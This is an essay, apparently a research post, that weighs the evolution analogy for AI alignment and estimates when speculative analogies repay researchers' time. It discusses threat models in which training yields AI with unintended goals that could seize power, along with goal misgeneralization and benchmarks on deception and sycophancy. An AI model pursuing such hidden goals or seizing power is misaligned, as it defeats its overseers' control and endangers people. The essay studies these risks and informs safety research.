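In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steve Byrnes objects to the comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad, human-like abilities. Evolution designed the human brain from scratch, and people can now think without further evolution. For AGI to develop in the same way, an automated search would have to produce the system's methods of learning and reasoning without the programmers understanding them.

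Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they had written every well-known one before. The Wright brothers similarly designed their aeroplane themselves, though they took ideas from soaring birds.

His argument also depends on automated search working best for programs that are too complicated for people to write but take little computing power to run. An image classifier, for example, has to recognise trucks of every shape and colour but can label thousands of pictures a second. A learning algorithm, however, may need weeks on a supercomputer, so trying out millions of them is impractical, and its basic principles are simple enough for people to work out.

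He prefers a different biological comparison:

| Part of AI development | Counterpart in the evolution comparison | Counterpart in Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers writing the code | None | Evolution |
| Code for learning | None | Human genome |
| Training | Evolution | Learning during one lifetime |
| Trained system | Human brain | How an adult thinks and acts |

In Byrnes's version, training resembles growing up. Researchers looking for the causes of bad behaviour might then study, for example, how children come to care about other people instead of how selection favoured brains. But Byrnes still expects very difficult inner alignment problems, so his objection to the comparison does not extend to the research it inspired.

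Byrnes's forecast looks about half right so far. Engineers did write the learning algorithms used to train today's language models. But the models' way of processing language emerged from training, and researchers still understand only part of it. Byrnes acknowledged in an update that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had in a sense acquired a learning algorithm through automated search. He did not think this type of learning would be enough for AGI. If he is wrong about that, the evolution comparison fits AI development better than he thought.

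### Why human abilities grew so quickly

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope mainly criticizes the forecast that an AI's abilities will suddenly improve across many areas while the methods for keeping it aligned stop working. Some alignment researchers expect this "sharp left turn", and they point out as evidence that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

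Pope thinks culture explains this. He argues that other animals pass on only their genes, so everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Humans can also pass on some of what they have learned. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

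So human progress accelerated when people began to keep the kind of knowledge that earlier generations had lost. AI developers waste far less learning, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of training millions of small models, deleting them and slightly changing the design. Pope therefore sees no comparable store of wasted learning that could suddenly become available to an AI.

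He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems helped with AI research or collected their own training data. But researchers can study both processes in existing systems. The dispute about evolution therefore matters in practice, because someone who expects a sudden leap has less reason to trust experiments on today's AI.

Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained people for one environment and then released them into another. A child today learns to like ice cream by eating it. In his view, prehistoric and modern people have gone through different training runs, so differences in their behaviour do not show how one trained system would act in a new environment.

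The CoinRun agent does show this, since the experimenters trained it in one kind of level and tested the same agent in another. If Pope is right, the CoinRun experiment, which the evolution analogy helped inspire, is better evidence of the danger than the analogy itself.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of his history misleading and disputes his account of how learning passes between generations. Some other animals also learn from their elders, as young songbirds do when learning to sing. If culture is not unique to humans, then why only human abilities grew so quickly needs more explanation. But the point about how developers spend their computing power does not depend on the answer.

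### Misleading names

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the field's vocabulary causes errors. His *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) draws on *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a 1976 memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He argued that someone who calls a loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show.

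McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Alternatively, the researcher could give it a name that describes what it does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

Turner makes a similar complaint about "mesa objective", "agent", "optimal" and many other terms. "Reward" is probably his best example. In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that affects how training changes a network. Turner thinks a trained system probably won't try to get as much reward as possible, but the word suggests something the network wants, which makes it natural to assume that it will. CoinRun gives him some support, since the agent earned reward only for reaching the coin but learned to run to the right.

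The term "mesa-objective" can mislead people in a similar way. Hubinger and colleagues define it only for networks that perform a search, and say that a trained network need not have a mesa-objective. Someone who knows the term but not its definition may assume that every AI has a hidden objective.

Turner estimates that he wasted about 3,000 hours, or roughly 19 months of full-time work, because of what he calls "word games". If 27 researchers each lost as much, the total would exceed the 500 researcher-months in the earlier example of lock-in. But this is one person's guess about his own past. The comparison with evolution can also account for only part of the loss, because several of the many terms he blames, including "reward" and "utility", did not come from it.

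In the first comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on alignment, agrees that the terms are suggestive. But he thinks they do little harm to people who have used them in technical work and learned to think about the actual training process. He also rejects Turner's view that the case for worrying about AI rests largely on word games.

Greenblatt and Turner tested their disagreement on Ajeya Cotra's argument about how training could produce an AI that seizes power. Greenblatt said the argument would work just as well if "reward" were replaced by a description of what had reinforced the AI's behaviour. Turner thought that without the word there would be less reason to expect the goals Cotra considered. Replacing a suggestive term is a good way to find out whether an argument depends on it, but informed people can still disagree about the result.

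Other commenters supported parts of both positions. One preferred to criticise bad reasoning instead of words, and did not want to keep explaining that "expectation" meant a weighted average. Another said they ask for a concrete example when someone uses a vague term, but that tracking the possible meanings takes so much working memory that it is almost impossible when tired. Technical experience may therefore protect people less reliably than Greenblatt suggests.

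One commenter had seen this confusion mainly among newcomers and suspected that recruitment was partly responsible, because inexperienced people often introduce the subject to people with even less experience. Another had chosen the username "mesaoptimizer" but no longer thought the concept was a good way to understand the problem.

### The argument after the 2025 book

The comparison reached a wider audience in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

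In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson summarises how Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that someone who knew only how natural selection worked would have struggled to predict that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Similarly, they argue, knowing how developers trained an AI would tell us little about what it would want after it became much more powerful.

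A taste for sugar was useful because sugar provides energy, but sucralose satisfies that taste while providing almost none. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the corresponding fear that an AI will satisfy its preferences with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. The book says developers will almost certainly fail to prevent this, which is a much stronger conclusion than Hubinger and colleagues drew from evolution in 2019.

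Part of the book's argument doesn't depend on evolution. According to Lawfare's review, the book claims that training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wants things. For instance, a chess engine protects its queen because this helps it win. That claim explains why a capable AI might pursue goals, but not why those goals would be harmful.

Several critics specifically criticized the analogy. The philosopher Will MacAskill complained of "weak arguments around the evolution analogy", in a review quoted by CPAML, the website of an Australian communist party. Transformer's *Book Review* questioned the related comparison between human power over animals and AI's power over humans, saying Yudkowsky and Soares had no compelling explanation for why people keep monkeys around.

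A later essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, objects that there is now better evidence. Knowing that most wars kill fewer than a million people might help someone guess how many will die in the next one, but it would be absurd to estimate deaths that way in a war for which there are already direct estimates. The essay allows that broad comparisons with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but says researchers can now learn more by testing how trained AI systems behave in new situations.

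The essay also argues that evolution had a harder task than AI developers do. Natural selection changes genomes, which can't specify in detail what an adult will want in every environment, whereas training changes the network itself. Evolution's failure to make people care above all about their genes is therefore weak evidence that training will fail to give an AI the intended goals.

But the essay accepts that evolution shows something more limited: a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want another. One commenter restated the underlying argument without evolution. A large network's high score does not show how the network gets it, so its behavior in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict without further study. This is the same problem as the red doors, and the CoinRun experiment shows that it can happen. Neither shows how likely it is in advanced AI or whether the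 result would be catastrophic.

### Lock-in or correction

Experimental research suggests that researchers corrected the analogy more than they became locked into it. They kept asking whether training can produce unintended goals, but gradually dropped assumptions they did not need. In 2019 the central case was mesa-optimization, in which a trained network has its own internal search and objective, as the human brain supposedly does. By 2022 researchers were studying goal misgeneralization in systems that might have neither, and Langosco and colleagues said that they had not demonstrated mesa-optimization.

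Critics of the comparison also received attention. Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that had also supported the CoinRun experiments. Byrnes published his objections only two years after *Risks from Learned Optimization*, whereas Mirowski's attack on the energy analogy in economics came more than a century after economists began borrowing from physics.

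Public debate is less encouraging. The 2025 book relied on the comparison after Byrnes and Pope had explained its main weaknesses, and later critics had to repeat some of the same points. This could be a sign of lock-in, or Yudkowsky and Soares may have considered the objections and found them unconvincing. The continued use of terms like "inner alignment" isn't conclusive evidence of lock-in either, since people can keep a term after changing their beliefs about what it describes.

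Researchers could distinguish lock-in from correction by asking people on both sides for forecasts before an experiment, such as how much increasing the variety in training would reduce goal misgeneralization in a large language model. If those who favour the evolution comparison changed their expectations when the results went against them, the framing would still be open to correction. If they treated every result as confirmation, that would suggest lock-in.

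Many introductory AI safety courses publish their reading lists, so researchers could also check whether the lists that include the evolution comparison include Byrnes's or Pope's objections. They could then ask students to explain inner alignment without mentioning evolution. If most could do so using the red doors or CoinRun, the analogy would no longer be necessary for understanding the problem, even if teachers still found it useful.

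## When would the same effort do more good elsewhere?

A programme of speculative analogies can return more than it uses and still be a poor way to spend people's time. In the example of the hundred analogies, the version with the better first look uses 260.8 researcher-months and returns 360, or about 1.4 months of value for each month of work. Ordinary research returns one month per month by definition, so the programme beats it. But the same people may have something better to do than ordinary research. If their best alternative returns r months of value per month, an analogy is worth trying only when

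p × V > r × c

If each month of work elsewhere produced 2 units of value (r = 2), the 260.8 months would have produced 521.6 units, which is 161.6 more than the work on analogies produced. Shimi made a similar comparison: he closed Refine partly because he thought his own research was more neglected.

### Low risk and high reward

Defenders of long shots often compare research to investing, where a balanced portfolio holds both risky and safe assets. Vickers argues in *Expecting the unexpected in the search for extraterrestrial life* that the comparison fails in an important respect. Investors take risks because they can hardly ever get high returns otherwise. If a safe asset promised a high return, buyers would soon bid up its price. Scientific questions have no such market, so scientists can sometimes choose projects that are both safe and very valuable.

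Vickers takes his examples from the study of planets around other stars. Astronomers can point the James Webb Space Telescope at gas giants, at the small rocky planets of the star TRAPPIST-1, or at a rocky planet that is falling apart and exposing its interior. All three will almost certainly teach them something, and TRAPPIST-1 also offers a small chance of finding life. Vickers considers giving one in every hundred days of telescope time to planets chosen more or less at random. He decides that this would be unreasonable with such targets available, since long shots are unnecessary when safer projects are just as valuable.

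He does not think this holds in every science. Astronomers who study these planets know that discoveries are plentiful. In the disputes over continental drift and the cause of ulcers, scientists were choosing between rival theories and lost years by neglecting the unpopular one. Even in astronomy, expectations can lead scientists to miss discoveries. Gordon Walker's group searched for planets for twelve years without checking for orbits shorter than 40 days, and the first planet found around a sun-like star, in 1995, has an orbit of four days. Vickers would therefore fund a risky project if it is not too expensive, its rewards could transform the field, and no safer project leads to similar rewards.

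Some alignment problems are now easy enough that someone who takes one up is very likely to get a result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten familiar faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Public benchmarks measure all ten, so a researcher can try a training method and learn within hours whether it helps. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

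The value of the result is less clear. Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training. Also, nobody can build a benchmark for a fault that nobody has noticed. An analogy that might lead to a new fix for sycophancy competes with a quick, dependable way to get the same reward, so it fails Vickers's last condition. An analogy that might help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves has weaker competition.

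Even there, researchers have found a measurable substitute. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one that stands in for the human supervisor. Two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Nine AI agents closed 97 per cent in five more days. But when Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). Safe projects may achieve only part of the larger reward, which leaves some room for speculative ones.

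Funders can also mistake unusual projects for risky ones. In a 2017 competition, NASA's reviewers marked 10 per cent of 1,577 proposals as both high-risk and high-impact. NASA funded 35 per cent of those, compared with 24 per cent of all proposals, and one of its directors took this as proof that NASA was not avoiding risk. Vickers doubts that many of these proposals were risky. Reviewers could call a project high-risk because it had little precedent, but the first landing of a probe on a comet was almost bound to be informative if the equipment worked. He would reserve "high risk" for projects whose chance of a significant result is well below average. By that standard, applying an established theory from physics to neural networks may be fairly safe, even if it looks strange to other alignment researchers.

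### The naming game

An analogy with no safer substitute still has to compete with other analogies, and the size of its possible payoff is only a weak reason to choose it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) describes this difficulty in a different debate. His *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* criticises some longtermists, who think that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do. When critics say that a claim about the far future lacks evidence, these longtermists reply that even a 1 per cent chance of its being true would be enough, because so much is at stake.

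Thorstad answers that anyone can name more possibilities with enormous stakes, which he calls the naming game. For example, he imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. That would be terrible, but nobody should plan for it. He thinks the only way to end the game is to argue about which possibilities are more plausible.

People can use the possibility of a large success to justify pursuing many different analogies. Studying the immune system might help solve alignment, but so might studying coral reefs, medieval guilds or jazz bands. If success would be equally valuable in each case, that value gives no reason to choose one over another.

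Thorstad also argues that most strong claims about the future must have very low probabilities, because competing claims cannot all be true. This part of his argument applies less well to analogies, because they compete only for people's time and more than one can be fruitful. Alignment researchers could learn something from both coral reefs and guilds, so the probabilities that each analogy is fruitful can add up to more than 1.

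His warning about using the same reply repeatedly applies better. For an analogy to help, the pattern has to be real in the source, carry over to AI, fit the kind of AI that developers build, and reach those developers in a form they can use. If each step has an even chance, given that the earlier ones succeed, the analogy has a 6 per cent chance of helping. If each has only a one-in-five chance, that falls to 0.16 per cent, far below the 1.4 per cent that the hundred analogies needed to break even with the better first look. A supporter who answers all four doubts by saying that the chance is at least one in five has therefore conceded most of the case.

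Richard Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticised, replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, not defending a particular probability. He argued that critics who dismiss a possibility with very high stakes have to show that its chance is negligible, not just that it is probably false. He added that neither side can treat its own starting estimates as the default. Both points are fair. An analogy with a 3 per cent chance of being fruitful may deserve a first look even though it will probably fail. But someone still has to judge whether the chance is 3 per cent or 0.03 per cent.

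Another commenter, David Mathers, suggested some ways to do this. Thorstad had compared the carols with the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will later become very low and stay there. Mathers noted that this hypothesis is much less specific than endless carols, that people have argued for at least part of it, and that people have a lasting motive to make it true.

An analogy likewise needs more in its favour than a large possible benefit. It should have evidence that the pattern exists in the source, a specific relation or method that AI researchers do not already have, and an early test that could count against it. The rainforest project that PIBBSS proposed had all three, and its early test was to check whether the pattern holds outside rainforests. The comparison with jazz bands has none of them until somebody says what musicians do that AI systems should copy.

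### Useful for this problem, and in time

One reader of *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* objected that ideas have to help with alignment, not just with some important problem. Kelvin's theory of vortex atoms advanced the study of knots and fluids but did little for chemistry, so it would not have satisfied a funder who wanted to understand atoms.

The hundred analogies break even only if at least 72 per cent of their value goes to the problem the funder cares about, since 260.8 researcher-months is 72 per cent of 360. If a quarter of the value goes to other fields, the gain shrinks from 99.2 researcher-months to 9.2. If half does, the gain becomes a loss of 80.8. A funder of science in general could count all of the value.

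The same reader did not want researchers to aim only at complete solutions, because an idea that fails overall may have a part worth keeping. But they warned that pushing people towards variety for its own sake could lead them to abandon principled thinking too early in favour of "wacky approaches".

A useful idea can also arrive too late. Suppose that successes take 10 years on average, and that a success which has not yet arrived is equally likely to arrive in any coming year. The waiting time then has an exponential distribution, and the share of the value that arrives within T years is

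1 − e^(−T/10)

| Deadline | Share of value that arrives in time | Return | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 65.3 | −195.5 |
| 5 years | 39% | 141.6 | −119.2 |
| 10 years | 63% | 227.6 | −33.2 |
| 15 years | 78% | 279.7 | +18.9 |
| 25 years | 92% | 330.4 | +69.6 |
| None | 100% | 360 | +99.2 |

The programme breaks even with a deadline of about 13 years. The 10-year average is invented, but not extreme, given how long novel papers take to show an advantage.

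Forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work now range from the next few years to the middle of the century, so it would be a mistake to rely on one row of the table. A funder can average over the rows instead, and one who gives equal weight to deadlines of 5, 15 and 25 years should expect to lose about 10 researcher-months, because the loss under the short deadline outweighs the gains under the longer ones.

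In 2022 Shimi wrote about a deadline 5 to 15 years away, the range where he said many people with short timelines put most of their probability. He agreed that fundamental science had usually been far too slow to meet such a deadline, but said researchers should find ways to speed it up. If successes took three years on average instead of 10, the programme would gain 31.2 even with a five-year deadline.

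The table assumes that the research displaced by analogies pays off before the deadline, which biases the comparison against analogies. If that research also takes 10 years on average, a five-year deadline reduces the benefits of both by the same proportion, and the programme still has a gain of about 39. A deadline favours work that pays off sooner. Fixing a fault that a benchmark already measures is usually quicker than developing an analogy, but another theoretical approach to alignment may be just as slow.

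### Cheap first looks by AI agents

The calculations so far assume that a person takes each first look. AI agents may soon do much of this work cheaply. Chen and colleagues put the price of an agent at roughly $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150.

Chen and colleagues assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each fault. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents shared their findings and tried roughly 150 methods per fault. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. These ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours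 on average.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the best of 150 noisy results will look better than it is. Still, if a field can try 150 methods on a problem in two days, it has time to try many that will probably fail.

In the example of the hundred analogies, if first looks took no researcher time, that would save 100 researcher-months and raise the gain from 99.2 to 199.2. The break-even success rate would fall from 1.4 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. With a five-year deadline there would still be a loss of about 19, so agents would have to make development faster as well.

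However, the agents did not explore very widely. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic kind of training. When an AI judge accepted only proposals it considered novel, the winning methods became more unusual than the human ideas. In a separate test of behaviour, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Wen and colleagues had found that agents settled on a few similar ideas unless each began with a different suggestion, and that different starting points led to much better results. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from starting agents on human ideas. People who know several fields may still be useful for suggesting starting points, but there is little evidence for this.

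Agents do much worse when a problem has no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the central question of one unpublished paper each, with six days and $3,000 per agent for running the model. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the experiments on the ten faults. They did all the engineering without help, and the papers' original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

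The agents mostly failed at first looks. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then argued that no approach of that kind could work, though it had more than 100 hours left. One author called this reasoning "a huge leap". A person who screened analogies this way would throw out many good ones. If a first look took no time but rejected half of the fruitful analogies and let through 5 per cent of the sterile ones, the hundred analogies would gain only 58.4, which is less than if a careful person spent a month on each.

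Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

### Judging as the scarce resource

Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for their lack of research taste by testing many ideas. The main bottleneck in alignment research could then become checking results rather than coming up with ideas, which seems likely for speculative analogies.

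Suppose agents propose another 1,000 analogies, only two of them fruitful, and do all the first looks without using any researcher time. If 5 per cent of the sterile analogies pass the first look, researchers will develop about 50 of them as well as the two fruitful ones. This work will take 1,240.8 researcher-months and return 360. To break even, the first look must pass no more than 1.3 per cent of the sterile analogies, about a quarter of the assumed rate, without rejecting more of the fruitful ones.

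AI reviewers might do some of the judging. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so the experiments don't show whether that reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Experts' time was scarce even in this study, which covered only two papers partly because an expert needed days to review each one.

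Agents could also change what researchers would otherwise be doing. Wen and colleagues argue that time people spend on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more. If agents take over the well-specified problems, those problems are no longer a person's best alternative, and r in the rule at the start of this section falls. This is probably the best reply to Vickers's objection as it applies to alignment, but it supports spending more human time on risky ideas in general, and analogies are only one source of those.

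### When to stop and how much to spend

At any point, an analogy deserves more work if

current chance of success × value of a success > r × work still to do

In the example, about 27 per cent of the analogies that pass the better first look are fruitful. If r is 1, 24 months of work remain and a success is worth 200, researchers should continue as long as they think the chance of success is above 12 per cent. A five-year deadline reduces the expected value of a success to about 79. This raises the threshold to 30 per cent, so even the analogies that passed the first look would not be worth developing.

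The rule excludes work already done, so the threshold should fall as a project gets closer to finishing. If 12 months of work remain after a year of progress, a 6 per cent chance of success is enough. But if the project still needs 24 months after that year, the threshold is still 12 per cent, as it was at the start, and the estimated chance of success should probably be lowered because of the delay.

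Suppose a second check after six months rejects four-fifths of the remaining sterile analogies and, wrongly, a tenth of the fruitful ones. It would save 73.8 researcher-months and lose 36 in returns, raising the programme's gain from 99.2 to 137.

Vickers gives a good example of a stopping rule for the telescope: look at the TRAPPIST-1 planets first, keep observing them if they have atmospheres, and otherwise move on to the other targets. The agents that gave up after a few small tests show that a stopping rule also needs to set how strong a test must be before a failure counts.

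A field should also limit its total time on analogies, because researchers will presumably try the most promising ones first. Suppose the first hundred contain two fruitful analogies, the next hundred contain 1.5 on average, and the hundred after that contain one. With the better first look, the first group gains 99.2, the second gains 19.4 and the third loses 60.4. The field should therefore stop after 200 analogies, which take about 511 researcher-months. That is 8.5 per cent of a year's work for a field of 500 people but only 2 per cent for a field of 2,000. The right percentage varies between fields, depending on how many promising analogies each has for its size.

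Vickers discusses setting aside roughly 5 per cent of the telescope's planet-watching time for high-risk targets, but rejects the idea for that case. He also cites a recommendation that American research agencies spend 8 per cent of their budgets on high-risk research. Figures like these are judgements, but a fixed upper limit protects a field if its estimates are badly wrong. If a field spends 5 per cent of its time on analogies and none of them produces anything, it loses less than three weeks of work a year.

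A reserved minimum protects unpopular ideas from rejection by committees. If 5 per cent of reviewers think an idea is worth pursuing, a randomly chosen panel of five will have a majority in favour about once in 860 times. A funder can avoid this by letting one enthusiastic reviewer approve a first look, then requiring wider agreement before anyone spends the next 24 months on the idea.
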